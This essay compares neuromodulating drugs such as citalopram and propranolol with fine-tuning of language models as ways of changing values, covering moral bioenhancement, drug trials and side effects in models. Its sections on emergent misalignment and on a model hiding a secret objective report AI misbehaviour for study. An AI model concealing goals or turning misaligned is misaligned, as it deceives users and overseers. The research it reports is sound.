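# Neuromodulating drugs and gradient training as ways of changing values

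## Two ways of changing what an agent values

Neuromodulating drugs and gradient training are two ways to change how an agent judges and chooses. The drugs act on people by changing how neuromodulators work. Neuromodulators are brain chemicals, such as serotonin and noradrenaline, that adjust the activity of many circuits at once. Several of the drugs are commonly prescribed for depression or high blood pressure. Gradient training acts on language models, the programs behind chatbots. To change a model's behaviour, a developer trains it further on examples of the desired behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits the examples better.

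A swallowed drug spreads through the brain, so a dose cannot target only a person's attitude to strangers, whereas a training set can contain only the behaviour its makers want. Both tools can still have effects that their users did not intend. Drugs prescribed for the heart or for low mood can shift moral judgements, and training on a narrow task can produce broad harmful behaviour outside that task, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

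### The proposal to improve morals by drug

Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs or other biomedical means to improve moral motives, judgement or conduct. People have always tried to improve one another through upbringing and education. Moral bioenhancement would add pills, brain stimulation and, as a more distant possibility, genetic changes. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) dates the debate to 2008, when two papers in a special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* took up the idea.

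One of those papers, *Moral Enhancement* (Douglas, 2008), defined the aim by motives. An alteration counts as a moral enhancement if one can reasonably expect it to leave the person with better motives, taken in sum, than she would have had without it. Douglas's examples of what a drug might weaken were a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Because the definition compares whole sets of motives, a pill that removed a prejudice but worsened several other motives could fail the test. Douglas then described a scenario in which this could hardly happen, stipulating that the pill's only effects were the psychological changes needed for better motives and whatever followed from those changes. That is a fair assumption for a philosopher asking whether such enhancement could ever be permissible, but it sets aside the practical question of how anyone would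 make such a pill.

The other 2008 paper, by Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, made a more urgent case, which they restated and defended in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They argued that human moral psychology took shape in small societies with simple tools, whereas a few people can now do catastrophic damage with nuclear or biological weapons. Harming people is also easier than benefiting them, since most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save as many. In their view, education had improved morals too slowly to keep up with technology. Because people often know what is right but fail to do it, they wanted biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, the two dispositions they took to be the core of morality. They conceded that such techniques were not imminent.

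The philosopher John Harris doubted that any intervention could target aversions to the wicked without affecting aversions to the good, and he suggested that a biological remedy for racism might also weaken ties of kinship. Persson and Savulescu answered that a stronger sense of justice would weaken kinship ties where these lead to nepotism, and that nobody should call this effect unwanted. This addresses Harris's example, but they give no reason to think that a real drug would weaken kinship ties only in those cases.

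Dubljević and Racine (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Meets Normative and Empirical Reality*, reviewed existing tools rather than imagined ones. They examined four types of drug (oxytocin, SSRIs, amphetamines and beta blockers) and three techniques of brain stimulation, and concluded that such interventions had either no morally enhancing effects or negative ones. In his university's press release, NC State's *Study* (2017), Veljko Dubljević said that many of the techniques do something, but that they are "all blunt instruments, rather than finely tuned technologies". Amphetamines, for example, raise motivation for every sort of behaviour, moral or not.

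In the Scientific American essay *"Moral Enhancement" Is Science Fiction, not Science Fact*, Dubljević compared using these tools to tuning clockwork with a hammer. Another argument in the essay would apply even to a more precise tool. He holds that a moral judgement balances quick evaluations of the person, the action and the consequences, so changing only one of them could do harm. A device that strengthened only the evaluation of actions might convince someone that it is wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. One that strengthened only the evaluation of consequences might make it seem right to kill a healthy passer-by for organs that would save five others.

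Some who are more sympathetic to the project share that worry. In *Moral Neuroenhancement*, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2018) use empathy as an example. More empathy is not always an improvement, because it can exhaust grief counsellors and it draws help towards one identifiable victim when the same help would do more good for unidentified people. They argue that a good agent has to respond flexibly, so turning one capacity up or down is an unreliable way to produce one.

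The debate has been slow to examine the unintended effects of drugs. Specker and colleagues sorted the arguments in 85 articles and found some about bluntness, but very little discussion of safety and side effects. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, regard a pill that makes people good by itself as unrealistic and see drugs such as psychedelics as aids to ordinary moral learning. The more immediate issue is medicine that people already take. Levy, Douglas and colleagues (2014), in *Are You Morally Modified?*, pointed out that tens of millions of people had taken the beta blocker propranolol over four decades, nearly all of them for reasons unrelated to morals. Most of the moral effects they reviewed were small, but they argued that small effects could still add up to a great deal across so many users.

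### How a drug changes a neuromodulator

Nerve cells pass many of their signals across synapses, contact points where one cell releases a chemical and proteins on the next cell, called receptors, respond when it binds to them. According to Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024), in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*, the chemical crosses tens of nanometres, and the signal arrives within about a millisecond and stays between the two cells. Neuromodulators such as serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine mostly diffuse out from the releasing cell instead, and can act on several nearby cells that carry the right receptor.

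Zhang, Monteggia and Kavalali (2025), in *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling*, write that the effects occur over seconds to minutes or longer, and that the function of this slow signalling is to set the state of a network. The anatomy is consistent with this function. The 2026 review *From lobotomy to connectomics* explains that the cells that make the three chemicals sit in small clusters in the brainstem and midbrain, and that their fibres spread to the cortex and to the limbic system, a group of regions involved in emotion.

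A drug can interfere at several points in this process. After release, a transporter protein pumps much of the chemical back into the cells that released it, which shortens the signal. This is called reuptake, and serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine each have their own transporter. A selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), such as the antidepressant citalopram, blocks the serotonin transporter, so serotonin stays outside the cell and acts for longer. A receptor blocker acts on the receiving cell. According to the medical reference StatPearls, propranolol competes with adrenaline and noradrenaline for beta-1 and beta-2 receptors. It occupies these receptors without activating them. This reduces the heart's response to stress hormones, but propranolol also acts in the amygdala, a region that helps to process emotion. Oxytocin is itself a signalling molecule, so researchers give people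 more of it, typically as a nasal spray.

The "selective" in "SSRI" refers to the drugs' chemistry. According to StatPearls, SSRIs have little effect on other transmitters such as dopamine and noradrenaline, although Levy and colleagues note that some of them do act on both. Even a perfectly selective SSRI would raise serotonin activity wherever the brain uses serotonin, whatever its function there. A drug can therefore act on exactly the intended molecule but only roughly produce the intended change in behaviour.

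To find out whether a drug changes judgement, researchers run a double-blind placebo-controlled trial. They randomly assign volunteers to take either the drug or a placebo, an inert pill that looks the same, so that on average the groups should differ in nothing else. "Double-blind" means that neither the volunteers nor the experimenters who deal with them know who took which. A volunteer who knew she had taken an antidepressant might act more kindly because she expected to, and an experimenter who knew might interpret her answers more generously.

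The result is usually a difference between two averages. For instance, Levy and colleagues reported that volunteers given a single 40-milligram dose of propranolol scored lower, on average, on a standard test of implicit racial bias than volunteers given a placebo. This difference does not show which individuals changed, and one dose in a laboratory is weak evidence about years of daily use. Blinding can also fail, because a volunteer who notices her pulse slowing may guess which pill she took.

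### How training changes a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, billions of them in a large model.

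Training sets the weights, and for that it needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual loss looks at each token in the training text, takes the probability that the model gave to that token, and averages the negative logarithms:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for all the weights together, T for the number of tokens, and x_t for the token at position t. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is about 0.69. If it gave one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Calculus then supplies the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that states how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction:

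θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The number η sets the step size. The algorithm repeats the step for each batch of examples, and the model gradually gives higher probability to text like its training data.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, perhaps a few thousand questions paired with the answers the developer wants. It can use the same arithmetic as the first stage. In reinforcement learning, another common method, the model writes its own answers, the answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. With either method, the model's answers to unrelated questions don't enter the calculation, so gradient descent does nothing to preserve them unless the developers add something to the training for that purpose.

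Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power and memory, so many experiments train a small adapter instead. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of the matrices, or tables of numbers, that contain them. If W is a matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers to train, less than one per cent of the almost 16.8 million in W. Anyone who keeps the adapter separate can remove it to restore the original model. Even a small adapter can change behaviour substantially, because the correction enters the calculation for almost any input, including text unrelated to the training examples.

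The counterpart of a placebo group is a second copy of the model that gets the same fine-tuning, but on examples without the ingredient being tested. If one training set consists of bad medical advice, the other might consist of good advice on the same questions. Both the placebo group and the second copy are matched controls, which means they are treated the same as the group or model they are compared with, except for that ingredient.

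Outcomes are harder to measure in language models than in many drug trials, where a volunteer may only have to press a key or divide some money. A model's reply to an open question is a passage of prose, and a study may collect thousands of them, so researchers often have a second language model grade them. The grader receives the question, the reply and written instructions, for example to rate from 0 to 100 how far the reply shows concern for human welfare. Researchers then report the average score or the share of replies below some cut-off. The grader's mistakes affect both figures, and the share also depends on the cut-off chosen, so it helps to check a sample against human ratings.

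### What counts as a change of values

A value change, in the sense that applies to both people and models, is a shift in dispositions to judge or to choose. Levy and colleagues make the same distinction for people. They use "moral decision making" to mean forming judgements about how someone ought to act, and "moral behaviour" to mean conduct that is guided by moral norms, conforms with them or violates them. A drug or a training run might change one without changing the other.

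Moral dilemmas measure judgement, while economic games measure choice, usually with real money. In the best-known dilemmas, volunteers judge whether it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum with a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. Language models can be given the same dilemmas and games, but much of the evidence about the models comes from free-form answers to questions such as what they would do with great power.

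None of these measures shows directly what a person values. Suppose a volunteer on some drug accepts more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. She may have become more reluctant to hurt the other player, who loses his share if she refuses. Or she may mind unfairness less, which, as Levy and colleagues observe, would make her easier to exploit. A measured change is also not necessarily an improvement, and the term "value change" does not imply that it is. Some forms of brain stimulation reportedly make people more utilitarian, meaning readier to judge an act by the total good it does, and in the NC State release Dubljević asked whether that makes anyone more moral.

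When a person makes a choice, she normally cares how things turn out, and she may feel guilty if she acts against her own standards. Whether a language model holds values in any such fuller sense is disputed, and a change in its answers does not settle the question. The comparison with drugs is still possible, because researchers in drug trials also record what people judge and choose, and infer the rest.

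Calling the drugs blunt instruments suggests that a more precise intervention would have fewer side effects. People who fine-tune a model can choose every example it learns from, which gives them far more control than a pharmacologist has over where serotonin acts. Does that control lead to fewer unwanted changes?

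## What precision, spillover and predictability mean

In ordinary speech, "precise" can mean any of four things, so whether an instrument is precise depends on which one is meant. An instrument has a narrow entry if it acts directly on few things, such as one protein or a small set of weights. It has a narrow specification if its users state in detail what behaviour they want, as a developer does by choosing every training example. Its footprint is the full list of changes it causes, across dispositions and situations, and is narrow if that list is short. The footprint is forecastable if someone could have written the list correctly before using the instrument. An instrument can have one of these properties without the others.

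### A narrow entry with a broad footprint

SSRIs act directly on few targets. According to *An update on the treatment of premature ejaculation*, the SSRI escitalopram had little or no affinity for more than 100 binding sites in laboratory tests. Pharmacologists often express selectivity as a ratio. *Relative Contributions of Norepinephrine and Serotonin Transporters to Antinociceptive Synergy* reports that blocking noradrenaline reuptake in rat brain tissue took about 50 times as much fluoxetine (Prozac) as blocking serotonin reuptake. Atomoxetine, a drug for attention disorders, was about 30-fold selective for the noradrenaline transporter over the serotonin transporter.

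These ratios compare proteins and do not measure how many functions depend on serotonin, which has a role in appetite, sleep, pain and memory as well as mood. An SSRI can therefore act very selectively on one protein and still have broad effects. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons make serotonin, but they release it widely, as *Serotonin regulation of behavior via large-scale neuromodulation of serotonin receptor networks* explains. It acts on several types of receptor that are distributed differently across the brain. Antidepressants also vary widely in their effects on the body. Toby Pillinger and colleagues pooled 151 studies and 17 reports from the US drug regulator, with 58,534 participants, to compare 30 antidepressants (not all of them SSRIs) with placebo. Their Lancet paper, summarised in HealthDay's *Antidepressants vary significantly in cardiometabolic effects* (2025),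 found that weight change differed by about 4 kilograms between some of the drugs.

A doctor chooses the drug and the dose, and the designers of a trial choose which outcome to measure, but these choices do hardly anything to specify which judgement the drug should change. This is the biggest difference between drugs and training, where the examples show the behaviour that the developer wants.

In language models, too, restricting what training can adjust does not guarantee narrow effects. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked each copy eight questions unrelated to code. Misaligned replies were most common, at 10.4 per cent, when they trained only an adapter of rank 1, the smallest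 possible. The rate fell to 7.4 per cent at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64, and to about 0.3 per cent when they trained all the weights.

This result comes from one model and one training set, with a single training run at each rank. The larger adapters also fitted the training data better, so rank was not the only difference between them. Smaller models of the same family showed no such peak at low rank. When the training set was bad medical advice, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned replies about 22 per cent of the time even when all its weights were trained. The experiment therefore does not show that small adapters are generally riskier, but it is a counterexample to the assumption that changing fewer numbers must change less behaviour.

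### Causal specificity

Philosophers of biology have drawn similar distinctions for causes. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connected the specificity of a cause with fine-grained influence, where many different settings of the cause each produce a different effect, and with the ideal of one cause with one effect. An on-off light switch has very little fine-grained influence because it has only two settings (Lean 2020, *Binding Specificity and Causal Selection in Drug Design*), but it may still control one lamp and nothing else.

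Training has far more fine-grained influence than a drug. A developer can choose among an almost unlimited number of training sets, and each could produce a different model. But suppose a thousand training sets each produced exactly the writing style the developer wanted, and every one also made the model flatter its users. The developer would control style very well but get the same unwanted change every time. Bourrat (2019), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that earlier mathematical measures of specificity mostly captured only one of the two concepts, and proposes a measure for the one-to-one kind.

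The one-to-one ideal more closely resembles a narrow footprint, and Lean works out what it means for drugs. Affinity is how strongly a drug binds to a protein. It is often measured as the concentration of the drug at which half of the protein is occupied, so a low number means a high affinity. Specificity is relative affinity. In the simplest case, it is the amount of drug bound to the target divided by the amount bound to a "decoy", a protein the designers want the drug to avoid. The result depends on which decoys they include, so a drug with the same affinity for its target can be specific against one set of proteins and unspecific against another. Fine-tuning can likewise look narrow if developers check only a few other dispositions.

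Which proteins count as decoys is partly a value judgement, and Lean compares it to the difference between a weed and a garden plant. For example, delayed ejaculation is an unwelcome side effect for many men who take escitalopram for depression, but doctors also consider the drug for premature ejaculation because of the same effect.

Lean suggests that a perfectly specific drug would approximate what Woodward calls an ideal intervention, which sets the value of one variable without directly affecting anything else. Such an intervention still changes whatever depends on that variable. A perfectly selective SSRI, for example, would come close to an ideal intervention on the serotonin transporter, but it would still raise serotonin activity throughout the brain. To have few effects overall, an instrument would have to act on something that little else depends on.

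Zero spillover is probably too strict a standard. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill thought that if a risk factor is associated with only one or a few diseases, this is strong evidence that it causes them. Other epidemiologists objected that this presupposes a dubious model in which each cause has one effect. Blanchard (2022), in *Specificity of association in epidemiology*, argues that specificity is useful for working out causes even if that model is false. For drugs and training, it is more useful to compare degrees of spillover.

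Such a comparison also depends on how often each situation occurs. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) shows that measuring how specific a causal variable is requires assigning a probability to each of its possible states. That result concerns the states of the cause, but measuring a footprint similarly requires assigning probabilities to situations. A model that misbehaves only when the user asks about boats has a small footprint in a general office and a large one in a harbour. Woodward calls a causal relationship stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. The boat model's misbehaviour is unstable in this sense.

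A footprint is therefore best recorded as a table with a row for each disposition, a column for each situation and a measured change in each cell. Nobody can fill in the whole table, but Ong, Sim and colleagues covered part of it in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They scored 67 behaviours across six sets of prompts for activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it runs.

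### Spillover and wanted generalisation

Spillover is any unintended change in other dispositions. It may be harmful, harmless or even welcome. Changes outside the training examples do not count as spillover if they are intended. For example, a developer who trains a model to be honest about chemistry presumably wants it to be honest about history too, since being honest about only one topic would hardly count as honesty.

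Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, produced a case of wanted generalisation. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In all 770 examples the user then asked whether the answer had been true, and the model replied honestly. After fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these examples, they gave it long tasks with a secret objective. In one task it had to book flights for conference visitors. They secretly told it to use only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more, and to keep this objective confidential.

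The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a hidden objective when asked directly. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time, and it made false admissions in at most 1 per cent of the cases where it had no such objective. None of the 770 training examples involved secret objectives or long tasks. The effect was weaker for questions about whether the model had done harm, and the training did not significantly change how often the model carried out its secret objective. The method also had a drawback, since it trained the model to give some false answers so that it could learn to admit them.

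Generalisation can also fall short of what developers want. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trained an honest persona inside a model to detect problems such as deception. A persona trained on some kinds of problem was also good at detecting most of the others, but it detected made-up statistics very badly unless its training had covered them. This failure is a gap in the target effect, the change that the training was meant to produce, so it does not count as spillover.

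Some developers rely on generalisation as a matter of policy. *Claude's new constitution*, an announcement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that models need to apply broad principles in new situations rather than mechanically follow specific rules. The document it introduces, *Claude's Constitution*, acknowledges that judgement adapts to new situations better than fixed rules do but is somewhat less predictable. A developer who wants good judgement therefore wants training to change the model's behaviour in many situations that are not in the training examples and cannot all be listed in advance.

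Wanted generalisation and spillover can look the same from the outside. A model trained to admit wrong answers starts to confess its secret objectives, and a model trained on insecure code starts to give harmful advice. In both cases a small set of examples changed behaviour in areas the examples didn't cover, and only the trainers' intentions make the first wanted generalisation and the second spillover. Harris, Persson and Savulescu had this kind of disagreement about whether weaker kinship ties would be a side effect of a stronger sense of justice or part of its purpose. It helps if developers state the intended range of a change beforehand, because otherwise they can call any welcome surprise a target effect.

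### Two imaginary instruments

Suppose an agent has four dispositions, and one scale measures every shift in them. Instrument A works rather like a drug. It shifts its target by 0.3 and each of the other three by 0.2, in every situation. Instrument B works more like training. It shifts its target by 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged in 95 per cent of situations, but in the remaining 5 per cent it shifts one of them by 0.9.

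Instrument A causes an average unwanted shift of 0.2 per disposition. Instrument B shifts one disposition by an average of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and leaves the other two unchanged, so its average over all three is 0.015.

| | Instrument A | Instrument B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the target | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average unwanted shift per disposition | 0.2 | 0.015 |
| Largest unwanted shift | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Share of situations with an unwanted shift | 100% | 5% |

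B's average unwanted shift is about 13 times smaller than A's, but its largest is 4.5 times as big. Part of the difference is because B has a stronger effect. If tripling the dose of A tripled all its effects, A would match B on the target and shift each of the other dispositions by 0.6. A's average unwanted shift would then be 40 times B's, but its largest would still be smaller than B's.

Which instrument does more harm depends on how harm grows with the size of a shift. If harm is proportional to size, B is much safer. If harm grows with the square, B is still safer. The expected harm across the three dispositions is then 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for A and 0.05 × 0.9² ≈ 0.04 for B. If harm grows with the cube, A is safer, at 0.024 compared with about 0.036 for B. Someone who can tolerate many small changes of character but not one rare, drastic change should therefore prefer A.

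The 5 per cent is also an assumption about how often users meet the sensitive situations. If one group of users met them more than two thirds of the time, B would have the larger average as well.

B is also harder to check. A tester who can measure a shift of 0.2 will find A's spillover in the first situation she tries. With B, a tester who tries 20 situations at random has a 36 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of missing the spillover, and she needs to try 59 for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If all her test questions are ordinary and the sensitive situations are unusual, she may never find it.

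A rare change can still be predictable. If the makers of B knew in advance which situations were sensitive, they could warn users or block those uses. The example shows only that one instrument can have a smaller average spillover than another but a larger worst case. It does not show that real drugs resemble A or that real training resembles B.

### Two kinds of numbers without a common scale

The example put both instruments on one scale, which real studies do not have. Drug trials often report a standardised difference:

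d = (average with the drug − average with placebo) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the volunteers' scores vary. If a drug raises the average rating by one point, d is 0.2 when the standard deviation is 5 and 0.5 when it is 2. So the same change gives a larger d when the volunteers' scores vary less.

Studies of emergent misalignment usually report a rate instead. Drake and Eberstadt count a reply as misaligned if the grading model gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate depends on these cut-offs, the questions asked and which replies are included in the total. When they repeated an earlier experiment on a version of Qwen specialised for code, 6.6 per cent of the coherent replies, or 4.8 per cent of all replies, were misaligned. Under their own scoring rule, which left out answers written as code, the figure was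 4.0 per cent.

Converting a difference between two rates into a standardised difference would mean little here, although formulas for doing so exist. No formula can establish how many misaligned replies are equivalent to a d of 0.2 on judgements about harm. The variation in a drug trial is mostly between people, while a model's replies vary because the program picks tokens at random from a single model. A rate also doesn't measure severity, so a reply that recommends petty cheating counts the same as one that praises genocide if both score below 30.

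The problem arises even within one technique. Ong and colleagues compare the sizes of side effects only within a single model, because the usable range of steering strengths differs greatly between models. Researchers can still compare drugs and training by asking, for each, whether a more precise version causes less spillover, whether the spillover appears everywhere or only in some situations, and whether anyone predicted it.

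### The reduction thesis and the relocation thesis

The hope behind more precise instruments is that they cause less unwanted change. Spelled out, the reduction thesis runs as follows:

1. Spillover occurs because an instrument acts on things other than its target.
2. A more precise instrument acts on fewer of those things.
3. Avoiding them does not cause new unwanted changes of similar size elsewhere.
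4. Therefore a more precise instrument causes less spillover, both on average and in the worst case.

The first premise is the most doubtful. An instrument that acts only on its target will still change many other dispositions if the target is connected to them. A perfectly selective SSRI would have this problem, and training a model might too, if writing insecure code and giving harmful advice depended on the same internal features.

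The relocation thesis starts from those connections:

1. A disposition shares much of its machinery with others, so changing it tends to change some of them as well.
2. Developers can remove unwanted changes in the situations that they specify or test.
3. This leaves changes in situations that they neither specified nor tested.
4. Those situations are the hardest to foresee.
5. Therefore a more precise instrument moves spillover to where it is harder to foresee.

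This argument is consistent with total spillover falling a long way while the remainder becomes harder to find, as with Instrument B. The argument's weakest step is the claim that some spillover remains. Correcting a model in a thousand tested situations might also correct it in the untested ones, since the generalisation that causes spillover could spread the correction too.

A fair test would compare a more precise and a less precise instrument that produce the same target effect, each with a matched control. Before looking at the results, researchers would write down which dispositions they expected to change and in which situations. The results would support the reduction thesis if the more precise instrument caused smaller unwanted changes on average and in the worst case, including in situations chosen to provoke trouble. They would support the relocation thesis if the average fell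 but large unwanted changes remained in situations nobody had listed. If greater precision increased spillover everywhere, both theses would be wrong about that instrument.

Drug trials are poorly suited to detecting relocation because a trial with two or three tasks samples very few situations. Models are easier to test because researchers can put thousands of questions to the same copy. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found evidence for parts of both theses in *Conditional misalignment*. Several remedies lowered the overall rate of misaligned answers but left some that appeared only when a prompt resembled the training material.

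## SSRIs and propranolol: changed judgements about harm and bias

Patients take SSRIs and propranolol for medical reasons, so any change in their moral judgement is a side effect. Researchers have looked for such changes mainly by giving healthy volunteers a single dose and then seeing how they respond to moral dilemmas, economic games or tests of prejudice.

### One dose of citalopram

The best-known of these trials is *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), by the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues. In this double-blind trial, each volunteer came to a hospital in Cambridge three times, at least a week apart, and took a different pill each time: the SSRI citalopram, atomoxetine or a placebo. This crossover design let the researchers compare each person's answers on citalopram with their answers on the other two pills,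 which removes much of the variation between people that makes small trials unreliable.

Atomoxetine acts on noradrenaline much as citalopram acts on serotonin, and it has similar side effects. If any drug that acts on the brain and causes slight nausea could change people's moral judgements, atomoxetine should have changed them too.

The trial had 30 volunteers, 13 of them men, averaging about 25 years old, according to Jim Hartland's teaching summary. The researchers excluded two people who had guessed which drug they took and two who did not believe the game was real. The count in the medical digest NEJM Clinician is 24, which is probably the number left after exclusions. The doses were probably 30 milligrams of citalopram and 60 of atomoxetine, the amounts Vlaev, Crockett and colleagues (2017) used at the same hospital in *Serotonin enhances the impact of health information on food choice*.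 Their description of the recruits and sessions matches the 2010 trial so closely that the volunteers were probably the same people.

About an hour and a half after taking the pill, the volunteers read a series of dilemmas and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was acceptable to harm one person to save several. Some dilemmas were impersonal, like diverting the runaway trolley. Others were personal, meaning the harm was direct and emotionally vivid. In the standard personal case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Siegel and Crockett (2013) explain in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that people are much less likely to approve of pushing the man than of diverting the trolley, even though the numbers of dead and saved are the same.

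Volunteers on citalopram were less likely to approve of harming one person to save many than they were on placebo or atomoxetine. The difference appeared only in the personal dilemmas, and it came almost entirely from volunteers who had scored high on an empathy questionnaire. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups each had only a dozen or so people, so the difference between them is much weaker evidence than the overall result.

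The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which each responded to 24 proposals. Eight offered a fair share of 40 to 50 per cent, eight offered 27 to 33 per cent, and eight offered 18 to 22 per cent. Volunteers turned down fewer unfair offers on citalopram than on either of the other pills.

The volunteers still noticed the unfairness, and according to Siegel and Crockett, neither their ratings of how fair the offers were nor their mood could explain the change. Refusing an offer costs the proposer money, so Crockett's team attributed both results to citalopram making people more averse to harming others. This is plausible, but the volunteers may instead have minded unfairness less, which a fairness rating would not detect.

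An earlier experiment by the same researchers supports the link with serotonin. In 2008 they lowered serotonin in 20 volunteers by depleting tryptophan, which the body uses to make it. According to NEJM Clinician, this was also a double-blind, placebo-controlled crossover trial, and a computer secretly played the proposer. With less serotonin, the volunteers rejected more unfair offers. Opposite interventions therefore had opposite effects in the same game, which is harder to explain as chance than either result alone.

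### A model of serotonin and social preferences

Siegel and Crockett proposed that serotonin raises the value people place on what happens to others. They drew this as a set of curves joining outcomes that a person finds equally good. A simplified formula contains the same idea:

U = x + αy

Here x is what the person gets, y is what the other person gets, and α is how much the first cares about the second. A perfectly selfish person has an α of zero. A kind person has a positive α and will give up money to benefit someone else. A spiteful person has a negative α and will pay to make someone else worse off. Many people dislike inequality, so their α is positive when they are better off than the other person and negative when they are worse off. In the model, more serotonin raises α and less lowers it.

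Suppose a proposer offers £2 out of £10 and keeps £8. Refusing gives both players nothing, so U is zero. Accepting gives the responder U = 2 + 8α, which is positive only if α is above −0.25. A responder who resents the unequal split and has an α of −0.4 will refuse, since 2 − 3.2 is negative. If citalopram raised her α to −0.2, she would accept, since 2 − 1.6 is positive. She would still dislike the proposer's gain, but not enough to give up £2 to prevent it.

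The model also fits studies of aggression. Siegel and Crockett cite a meta-analysis of 175 samples and more than 6,500 people, which found that lower serotonin was reliably linked to more aggression. The results varied widely between studies, and the meta-analysis could not explain why.

Siegel and Crockett also discuss a competing explanation for the dilemma results. Serotonin seems to make people and animals hold back when they expect something unpleasant. Someone reading about pushing a man to his death might therefore say no because the description puts her off, not because she cares more about the man. In one experiment Siegel and Crockett cite, negative emotions made people more likely to answer "no" both when asked whether harming one person was permissible and when asked whether not harming him was. It is hard to tell such a reflex from a change in what the person values using only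 yes-or-no answers.

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used a better test, with real pain and real money. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either 30 milligrams of citalopram or a placebo, and adjusted an electric shock to the wrist until each person found it mildly painful. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between options that combined different amounts of money for themselves with different numbers of shocks. The shocks would go to the volunteer in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out.

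The researchers fitted a formula to each volunteer's choices. Leaving out a factor for the extra weight that people give to losses, it is:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Δm is the extra money from switching to the alternative option, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how attractive the switch is. The number κ (kappa) measures aversion to harm. At κ = 0 a person accepts any number of shocks for more money. A person is indifferent when ΔV is zero, so avoiding one shock is worth κ/(1 − κ) units of money to her. This amount rises steeply as κ approaches 1. Each volunteer had one κ for her own pain and another for the stranger's.

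People on placebo valued avoiding a shock at 44 pence when it was for a stranger and 35 pence when it was for themselves. People on citalopram valued it at 73 and 60 pence. Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 35 fewer shocks for strangers and 30 fewer for themselves. The test statistics imply standardised differences (d) in κ of about 0.5 for strangers and 0.6 for the self. The drug did not change how much pain people could bear. A general reluctance to act could not explain the effect either, because some trials required a key press to add shocks and others to remove them.

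This is the strongest evidence in the series that citalopram changes choices about harm, but it also counts against the idea that the drug acts specifically on concern for others. The price of a stranger's pain did not rise more than the price of one's own, as it should have if citalopram had mainly raised α. Crockett and colleagues concluded that serotonin probably affects how people weigh bad outcomes against good ones in general. In a parallel study of 86 people, they tested levodopa, which raises dopamine. Levodopa did not significantly change κ for either person, but it reduced the extra care people took over strangers, and those who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks than people on placebo.

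Giving people citalopram to make them gentler with strangers would therefore also make them more protective of themselves. The drug may also affect choices unrelated to harm. In the food study, which probably used the 2010 volunteers, Vlaev and colleagues asked people to choose between healthy snacks such as fruit and less healthy ones such as cakes. Participants chose the healthy snack 60 per cent of the time on citalopram and 45 per cent on placebo. On atomoxetine they chose it 54 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from either. Citalopram also made people less hungry, which may explain part of the result. Even so, the same dose seems to have changed answers about killing, responses to unfairness and choices of snack.

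### Longer courses of SSRIs

Single-dose trials are weak evidence about long-term use, and one dose may not have the assumed effect of raising serotonin. Langley, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, note that one dose of an SSRI can lower serotonin in some brain regions, and that some of the drugs' effects on the brain may appear only after two to three weeks. A single-dose trial can therefore show that the drug changed people's answers that day, but not that higher serotonin caused the change.

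Some longer studies do point in the same direction. Siegel and Crockett describe an experiment in which people who had taken citalopram for two weeks behaved less selfishly in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do better if they cooperate than if both are selfish. But people also cooperate more when they expect their partner to, so the drug could have changed their expectations instead of their preferences.

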